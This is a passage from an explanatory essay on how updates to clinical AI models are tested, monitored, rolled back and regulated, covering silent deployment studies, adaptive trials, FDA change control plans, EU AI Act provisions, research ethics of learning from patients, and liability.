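Suppose the old model scored 0.6 on the old data and the new one scores 0.8 on the new data. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero and the whole gain comes from easier cases. If it still scores 0.6, the whole gain comes from the update. The change a developer would normally report equals learning minus potential.

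Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on X-ray models with simulated changes in the patient population. In one experiment, the model scored best when potential was lowest, which suggests that easier data contributed more than better learning. In another, they froze all but the last layer of the network. Its retention stayed fairly stable, but it learned less than the new data required, and its performance gradually fell. A hospital that demands high retention may therefore get a model that adapts poorly.

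A sealed test can catch overfitting, forgetting and harm to patient groups with enough cases in the test set, but it can't show whether the live record system will supply the same data or what clinicians will do with the output.

### Running silently beside the live version

In a silent deployment, the new version makes predictions for current patients, but clinicians don't see the predictions. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, ran 12 models this way at Stanford for about five weeks. When a doctor ordered a blood test, a model predicted whether the result would be abnormal. The models were trained on records from 2015 to 2021.

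| Test result predicted | AUC on old records | AUC in silent deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Hemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 |

All 12 models had a lower AUC in live use, by 0.01 to 0.08 and about 0.05 on average. The smallest drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all 12 models would drop by chance alone. Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes: patients or practice had changed, some data in the research database were not available when the models made predictions, and the links between the two data systems were imperfect. They recommend basing the final decision to deploy on results from silent testing when possible.

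These were new models, but the gap matters for updates too. Suppose the current version has a live AUC of 0.80 and its replacement scores 0.83 on old records. If the replacement's AUC falls by 0.05 in live use, to 0.78, it will be worse than the current version. The hospital should run both versions on the same live patients and compare the results. Computing costs need not prevent this. Cloud computing for all 12 Stanford models cost less than $300, not counting the staff who built and maintained the system.

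When a new version runs silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, the hospital can count the alerts it would have sent but can't tell whether doctors would have read them or whether patients would have benefited. The comparison with the live version can also be unfair to the new one, because clinicians respond to the live version's alerts, and their responses can change the outcomes used to judge both.

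### Limited release, monitoring and rollback

In a limited release, clinicians on a few wards, or those treating a random share of patients, see the new version's output. This can expose practical problems that earlier tests miss. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on old images but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet connections caused rejected images and time-outs, and disrupted nurses' work.

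Random assignment also gives the hospital a fair comparison of patients' outcomes under the two versions. Stanford's software can randomise whether clinicians see a prediction. But a limited release can easily miss rare harm. If an update causes one serious error per 1,000 patients, a release to 500 patients has a 39% chance of including at least one such error. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 patients, and someone still has to recognise that the software caused the error.

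Monitoring continues after full release, and it works best when the hospital has decided in advance what result will trigger action. For example, a hospital might decide to withdraw an update if its sensitivity over the latest 100 septic patients is below 85%. If true sensitivity is still 90%, there is about a 4% chance of a false alarm. If it has fallen to 80%, there is about an 87% chance of detecting the fall. But at ten septic patients a week, collecting 100 cases takes ten weeks, and by then an update with 80% sensitivity will have missed about ten more patients than the old version would have.

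Checking more often doesn't remove this trade-off. A hospital that runs an independent test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for tests with known error rates, and for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen. A change in the data can appear within hours, but it doesn't prove that predictions are worse. Plans for monitoring after deployment appear to be rare. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had one.

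Rollback replaces a faulty update with an earlier version. It works quickly only if the hospital has kept the old model, its alert threshold and the data connections it needs. The old version may also have become less accurate since it was retired, so the hospital should keep running it silently for a while after the update. Rollback stops further errors from the update but can't undo treatment that patients have already received. Records made while the faulty version was in use also remain, and they can contaminate the next round of training unless someone marks them.

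### A monitor that does not learn from the correction

These checks take weeks or months, which is too slow for a system that adapts while a clinician is using it. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) proposes safeguards for this kind of adaptation in segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour on a scan. If a radiologist corrects a tumour's outline on one slice, the system might adjust its outlines on the other slices, so a mistaken correction could spread through the whole scan.

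Zhu argues that such adaptation should be bounded and reversible, and that this matters more than speed. The system may change only limited parts, such as its prompts or a small set of added parameters, and it saves its state before each change. A separate monitor then checks the result. If the monitor rejects the change, the system restores the saved state and either asks the radiologist another question or sends the case for full review.

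The monitor's parameters stay fixed, and developers calibrate it on data that play no part in the adaptation. If it learned from the clinician's response that triggered the update, a radiologist who mistakenly included healthy tissue in the outline would change both the model and the standard for judging it, and the monitor could approve the error. Developers keep test sets sealed for the same reason, so that the data used to make a change are not also used to evaluate it.

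Zhu adds a protected reference set, a fixed collection of cases on which performance must not fall by more than a specified tolerance. The test compares the corrected model with the model at the start of the case, so small losses from successive corrections add up. If the tolerance is one point and each correction lowers performance by half a point, the third correction exceeds the tolerance.

Most changes disappear when the case ends. To carry a lesson over to later patients, the system needs evidence from more than one case:

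- if several radiologists independently make the same kind of correction, it can enter a shared memory through periodic, audited updates;
- if only one radiologist keeps making it, it affects only that person's results;
- if it happens once, the system discards it;
- if radiologists consistently disagree, similar cases go to a human for review.

This rule should keep most individual mistakes out of the shared memory, but it protects less well against a habit that all the radiologists at a hospital share. Zhu acknowledges that the shared memory could entrench institutional bias, and that the rule would delay learning from a lone specialist who is right.

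The monitor has its own weaknesses. Estimates of a model's reliability tend to be least accurate on unusual scans, where adaptation is most tempting, and a frozen monitor can go out of date. Zhu recommends reporting how often the system rolls back an update, because a monitor that never rejects one may not be working. Zhu's proposal is one author's perspective on segmentation and contains no experiments, so nobody yet knows how many bad updates such a monitor would stop.

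### Trials of systems that keep changing

Conventional trials test a fixed version of a model. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) argues that this suits language models poorly because, even if the weights stay fixed, users learn new ways of prompting the model, staff change, and other AI tools enter the same workflow. It proposes dynamic deployment, in which the model keeps learning during the trial and researchers evaluate the whole system, including its users, its interface and the process that updates it.

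They point to adaptive drug trials as a precedent. For more than 30 years, some early trials have used each patient's result to revise the algorithm that assigns the next patient's treatment, so researchers can run a trial while an algorithm learns. But the drugs in those trials stay the same, while in a dynamic deployment the treatment being tested changes.

The main objection is that such a trial may not show which version worked. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of control patients die. Three successive versions of the system each treat the same number of patients, with death rates of 8%, 8% and 11%. The average death rate with the system is 9%, so the trial suggests a benefit, but the hospital is left with the third version, which had a higher death rate than the control group.

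Rosenthal and colleagues concede that it may not be feasible to separate the contributions of the system's parts, but argue that this isn't necessary because what matters is how the whole system affects patients. This is a fair answer if the hospital is deciding whether to adopt a particular updating process. The trial then tests that process, much as Jenkins and colleagues propose validating an updating system as a whole. The trial gives less assurance about the next version, especially if the developer changes the data source or the underlying language model.

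Researchers can recover some of the missing information by recording which version each patient's clinician used and randomising patients throughout the trial, so that every version has its own control group. But to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% with 80% power, the trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group for every version. It might recruit that many for a model that changes once a year, but not for one that changes every night.

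*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* raises the more immediate concern that an update partway through a trial can put patients at risk before anyone has validated it. Dynamic deployment therefore doesn't replace the checks before release. Rosenthal and colleagues themselves doubt that it suits surgical robots or systems that act without a human, and expect it to help more with writing notes than with reading images.

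### Online updates or scheduled batches

Online updating is faster than periodic releases only when outcomes are known quickly. If a new infection changes which patients deteriorate within a day, an online model could begin to adjust that week, while a model with quarterly releases might take three months, plus time for testing. Online updating loses this advantage for slow outcomes such as 90-day survival.

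Data errors are easier to find when a model is updated in scheduled batches than when it learns online, from each new record. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting a result in different units and takes a week to correct the mistake. Both kinds of model may give bad predictions during that week. A team preparing a quarterly release can find the faulty records and remove them before training. An online model may already have learned from them, so its predictions can stay wrong after the laboratory has corrected the units. Burgon and colleagues note that updating in distinct steps gives evaluators clear points at which to compare versions.

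A scheduled release is also easier to reverse, because the hospital knows which version came before it. An online system can save a copy every night, but someone has to work out which copy was the last good one. If the fault began three weeks before anyone noticed, restoring that copy also discards anything useful the system has learned since, which it can recover only by retraining on cleaned records.

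Restricting what an online update can change reduces these risks. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) studies online methods with performance guarantees because frequent updating can fit a model too closely to recent data. A mistake in simple recalibration is easier to find and reverse than one that affects the whole model. Where labels arrive within days, a hospital could reasonably allow online recalibration with a frozen monitor and a limit on the total change. Retraining and any change to a treatment policy could wait for scheduled releases.

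## Regulation of changing devices, and whether learning from patients is research

An update may need a regulator's permission even if it passes all its tests. In the United States, a manufacturer can get that permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which covers changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

### What a US change plan contains

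The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The agency explains what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025. The guidance itself isn't binding, but the FDA expects a manufacturer to follow its plan once the agency has authorised it. A plan has three parts:

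- the description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve;
- the modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance;
- the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without losing more than a stated amount of sensitivity compared with the original device. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90%, the margin is two points, and a retrained version has a sensitivity of 89.4%. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to +0.4 points, and false alarms have fallen significantly,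 the manufacturer can release the version without asking the FDA again. If a smaller test gives the same estimate with an interval from −2.3 to +1.1, the manufacturer can't, because the interval includes losses of more than two points.

In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

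A change qualifies for a plan if it is specific, the manufacturer can test it, it maintains or improves safety or effectiveness, and it keeps the device within its intended use. The FDA gives three broad types of change: better performance from retraining, new or additional inputs, and some changes in use, such as better support for a group of patients already covered. For example, a plan could let a skin lesion program run on new phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but it could not turn a tool for doctors into one for patients.

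The manufacturer must also follow the protocol exactly. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan. The company needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the change. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, warns that a device changed outside its plan without authorisation may count as "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. A failed test is less serious. The manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change, but it may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.

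The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against the gradual losses that Feng and colleagues call bio-creep. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The law requires them to compare the new device with the marketed one as it was before any changes under its plan, which gives similar protection across products. But once the FDA has cleared a later submission that includes those changes, the changed device can become the comparator. Small losses could therefore still build up over several submissions, though the FDA would have a chance to notice them at each one.

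### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA will consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". It describes these as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set limits on what the software may change. For example, a plan might let a risk model recalibrate itself weekly but require human review if any predicted risk changes by more than a fifth.

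Plans can also cover software that changes differently at different hospitals. The manufacturer then has to explain which local conditions justify a change, and each site's labeling should describe the version in use there. In the ventilator example, the company retrains the software for patients with a particular disorder, checks the new settings against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the update only at the sites where it applies.

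The FDA advises that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. This advice is not well suited to site-specific updates. Testing at other sites shows whether a model works elsewhere, but the manufacturer of a model updated for one hospital would also need to test it on recent cases from that hospital that were not used in training.

The FDA's questions for manufacturers are especially hard to answer for a system that learns from overrides. If clinicians' judgments serve as the correct answers, the agency asks how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were and what information they had, but an ordinary override log may contain none of this.

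The FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard are related to the device's own errors. Suppose a model catches 80 of 100 septic patients and doctors miss 15. If the doctors' misses are unrelated to the model's, the records will contain 85 cases, of which the model caught 68, and its measured sensitivity will be the correct 80%. But if the doctors relied on the model and missed only patients it had also missed, it will have caught 80 of the 85 recorded cases, and its sensitivity will appear to be 94%. A model that falls short of a fixed target could therefore appear to meet it if the developer tests it against the diagnoses of doctors it influenced.

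### Updates that leave no public trace

Few of the devices counted in the first section had reports of retraining or a change plan. As change plans become more common, updates will be harder to count. A manufacturer that follows its plan records the change in its own quality system and makes no new submission, so a study that traces devices through FDA approvals would miss the change. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, but a planned change may never happen. Labeling and version histories would be better sources, if manufacturers keep them up to date and researchers can get them.

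### Decision support that needs no device review

Some clinical software never reaches this system, because Congress excluded certain decision support from the legal definition of a device in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
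- it lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without having to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued new guidance on these conditions in January 2026. According to Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026), the guidance describes when decision support may fall outside the definition of a device and when the agency may use enforcement discretion, or choose not to enforce its requirements. This discretion can cover software that offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate.

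A program that reads chest X-rays still counts as a medical device. Software that warns that a patient will deteriorate within hours is harder to classify, partly because the doctor may have no time to check the basis for the warning. In an example from Singh and colleagues, heart failure software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor based on the patient's record. It could well avoid review if it shows the doctor the guideline and the relevant test results.

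If it does, its developer needs no change plan. The FDA would not review how the software learns from overrides, and suppression bias could remove the recommendation through an update that no one had to test first. The hospital would have to set its own conditions for accepting updates, perhaps in its contract with the developer.

Learning from overrides could also undermine the exclusion. Suppose the adviser originally ranks treatments by guideline, which a doctor can check, then learns to rank them by a reward model. She can't easily check a ranking that depends on capability weights and thousands of colleagues' clicks. If the software still displays the guideline as its reason, she no longer sees the real basis for the recommendation. An update could therefore turn unregulated software into a device even though the screen looks the same. Legal 500 similarly says that a new feature or a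 single marketing claim can change a product's regulatory status while its technology stays the same.

### Generative devices and the 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI devices can change in more ways than the models most plans were written for. In a paper released on 18 August 2026, the FDA discussed the parts it expects may change after a device's release: the underlying model, prompts, retrieval methods, guardrails, the logic that coordinates the parts, and the user interface (Crowell, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*).

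Many of these products are built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that often belongs to another company. If that company changes the model, a device can behave differently even if its manufacturer has changed nothing. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, monitoring after release may need to cover the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, including some about master files for foundation models. In a master file, a supplier gives the FDA confidential technical information that a device manufacturer can refer to without seeing it. This could help the agency assess a foundation model, but the manufacturer would still need warning before the model changed.

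The FDA also asks how to test devices that accept almost any question. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on its clinical knowledge, safety and communication. It would then have to work in real or realistic conditions, which could include running silently alongside normal care. Regulatory requirements would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

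The FDA describes *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as intended for discussion only, neither draft nor final guidance. It leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model companies, supported judging risk by a device's independence and the consequences of its errors, but asked for refinements (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It also asked the FDA to clarify that the framework doesn't apply to software that doesn't legally count as a device.

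Congress may change the rules for updates first. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy, the PATIENT AI Act, which would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis. He invited comments until 1 December. Rolling review could help with improvements that nobody foresaw when the FDA authorised the device, which a change plan can't cover. How well it would protect patients depends on how much evidence the FDA would require for each change.

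### Feedback loops and planned changes in EU law

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable safeguards. An AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if European device law requires an independent body to assess it.

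Article 15(4) clearly covers error amplification, in which a model's mistakes corrupt the labels for its next update. It fits the hypothetical deterioration alert that stopped firing because treatment had worked less well. The alert's original output wasn't biased, so a developer could argue that the article didn't apply until the update had already gone wrong. A developer who releases a retrained version each year might also argue that the product doesn't "continue to learn", although yearly retraining can create the same loop. A regulator concerned with patient safety should reject both arguments, but the article's wording allows them.

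Article 43(4) of the AI Act resembles the American change plan. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But for systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the developer specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. European device law has its own rules about changes, so an update that is exempt under the AI Act may still need review as a change to a medical device.

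The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the Omnibus had moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk requirements wouldn't apply to them directly. If legislators accept this, the two articles would affect clinical AI mainly through any requirements the EU later added to its device rules.

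### Does learning from patients count as research?

Device law asks whether a changed product is safe and effective. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, raise an earlier question, which is whether a system that learns from patients is doing research on them. Their argument can be set out as follows:

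1. Clinical practice aims only to benefit the patient, while research aims to produce knowledge that applies more generally. This distinction comes from the Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics from 1978.
2. Training a clinical model before release is research.
3. Learning after release is essentially the same process with new data.
4. A patient would usually benefit just as much from a system that didn't learn from her data, so the learning must be meant to help others.
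5. The learning gives developers interests that can conflict with the patient's, and it can expose her to extra risks and burdens.
6. Continued learning is therefore research, and the patients are research subjects.

The pneumonia patient from the first section illustrates the fourth premise. The system would have given her the same advice at two in the morning if it had stopped learning the day before. Her readings and outcome could change the advice only for later patients.

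Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for a device that learns only to serve one person, such as an implant that gets better at predicting its owner's seizures. The exception no longer applies if the manufacturer also uses that person's data to improve other people's implants.

Sparrow and colleagues' claim about conflicting interests is clearest when a product is new. Its manufacturer needs data, so it has a reason to encourage doctors to use the product even when a patient doesn't need it. Data from a patient with a rare condition might be especially useful. Doctors might also order extra tests to label the data, which could lead to unnecessary treatment, though they admit that this concern is somewhat speculative. Even an update that improves the system carries a risk, because doctors may keep trusting it too much or too little.

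The most disputable part of the argument is the claim that all learning from patients is research. When ward staff notice that most of their alerts are false and raise the threshold, they use past patients' data to change the care of future ones, but few people would call this research. Halving every predicted risk because observed rates are half as high as predicted seems similar. Sparrow and colleagues reply that a model's learning produces general knowledge about the world, even if nobody can read it. This reply is more convincing for a treatment policy learned from thousands of patients than for a single correction factor.

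The case for research protections also depends on whether a patient only supplies data or is also treated by a version that nobody has tested. With yearly retraining, doctors use a fixed, tested version while the manufacturer collects data for the next one. The patient's data still serve other people, so the fourth premise applies, but she avoids the risk of a system that changes during her stay. When a system learns drug doses online, the patient both supplies data and is treated by an untested version, and the case for protections is much stronger.

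### Quality improvement and the learning health system

The main alternative views come from earlier debates about how hospitals learn. Quality improvement uses data to improve care immediately in a particular place, without seeking general findings. Hospitals often exempt such projects from research review. Sparrow and colleagues accept that this description plausibly fits a system trained only on one hospital's patients. They still oppose a general exemption, because the learning carries risks and changes the relationship between patients and those who treat them.

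In a learning health system, a hospital produces knowledge as part of everyday care. Faden and colleagues argued in 2013 that the need for outside ethical oversight of a learning activity should depend on its risks and benefits, not on whether someone calls it research or practice. This answers the objection about the alert threshold well, since a small recalibration would need little oversight and a changing treatment policy would need a lot.

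Sparrow and colleagues reply that the relationship with the patient matters as well as the risk, since a doctor should put her patient first and a developer might not. They also note that other supporters of the learning health system want research-style rules for activities that place extra burdens on patients. The two sides may therefore agree in practice about the riskiest systems and disagree mainly about the safest ones.

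A third comparison, with surgical innovation, is less helpful. Surgeons sometimes try new operations outside research rules because they hope to help a particular patient, and because a trial might require sham surgery. But most patients gain nothing when a system learns from their own data, and a trial comparing an adaptive system with a locked one needs no sham surgery.

### What each view means for consent and review

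| View of continued learning | Ethics review | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A research ethics board reviews it first | Written consent by default, though the board may waive or simplify it |
| Learning health system | Depends on risks and benefits | Depends on the same assessment |
| Quality improvement | Often exempt from research review | Usually no separate consent |
| Care tuned to one patient | None beyond that for ordinary care | Consent to treatment |

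Sparrow and colleagues recognise that asking every patient for written consent could make some diagnostic systems impractical. They would let ethics boards accept oral consent, or treat consent to using the system as including consent to its learning. They want boards to decide case by case until there is more experience.

Asking for consent can also bias the data. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a hospital's patients, and 60% of its members agree to take part, compared with 90% of everyone else. The group then supplies only 14% of the training data, and the updated model may work less well for its members.

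American law already allows much learning without individual consent. Health privacy law permits research on de-identified records without the patient's authorisation. But the data an override learner needs may be hard to de-identify, because the developer must link each recommendation to a later outcome. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks manufacturers whether their data collection complies with the rules on human subjects and clinical investigations, where these apply, but it doesn't settle whether learning from patients is research.

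If learning from overrides is research, clinicians may be subjects too. The software that Singh and colleagues propose would estimate each clinician's capability and show shortfalls to supervisors. A nurse practitioner could reasonably want to know about the rating before his first override, and to have some say in who sees it.

Treating learning from patients as research would affect the design of shared models most. When hospitals pool their learning, an update can help the majority but harm a smaller group. Sparrow and colleagues consider it very hard to justify asking people to take on risks for research that is likely to worsen care for patients like them, and conclude that this severely limits federated learning. Their conclusion depends on how developers release updates. If developers reject any version that harms an important group, its members may not benefit from an update, but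 they won't get worse care because of it.

Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting only some devices learn, treating their use as research, and then giving the resulting update to everyone else. This is probably their most practical proposal, because it fits scheduled releases, limits the number of patients who need to give consent and leaves time to test each version. The consenting hospitals would still have to be similar enough to the others for the update to work there.

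### Who is liable when an update causes harm

Existing rules only partly settle liability for harm from clinical AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reported in late November that interested groups were still debating how liability should work.

In the United States, an injured patient might sue the manufacturer over a defective product, or the doctor or hospital for negligence. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, blocks many state-law claims against manufacturers. Most AI devices come through the less demanding 510(k) route, which generally gives manufacturers much less protection. Following an authorised change plan would help a manufacturer show that it acted carefully, but wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim.

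The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses changing products more directly. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after release if the cause was a software update under its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

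Patients may still struggle to prove that an update harmed them. Suppose an update lowers a sepsis model's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and the new version misses everyone the old one would have missed. Of every 20 patients the new version misses, the old one would have caught 10. A missed patient who knows only these figures can show a 50% chance that the old version would have caught her sepsis, which falls just short of the usual standard of "more likely than not".

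If the hospital had kept the old version and her data as they stood at the time, it could run that version on the data to see whether it would have raised an alert. She would then have to show that her doctors would have acted on the alert and that earlier treatment would have helped. This test is much harder with an online system, because someone must have saved the exact version that was running that night.

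Liability may also affect what the system learns. A doctor who worries that a lawyer will read her override log has an incentive to accept advice she doubts, or to choose the most defensible reason for an override from the menu. Her response would then reflect her fear of being sued more than her patient's condition.
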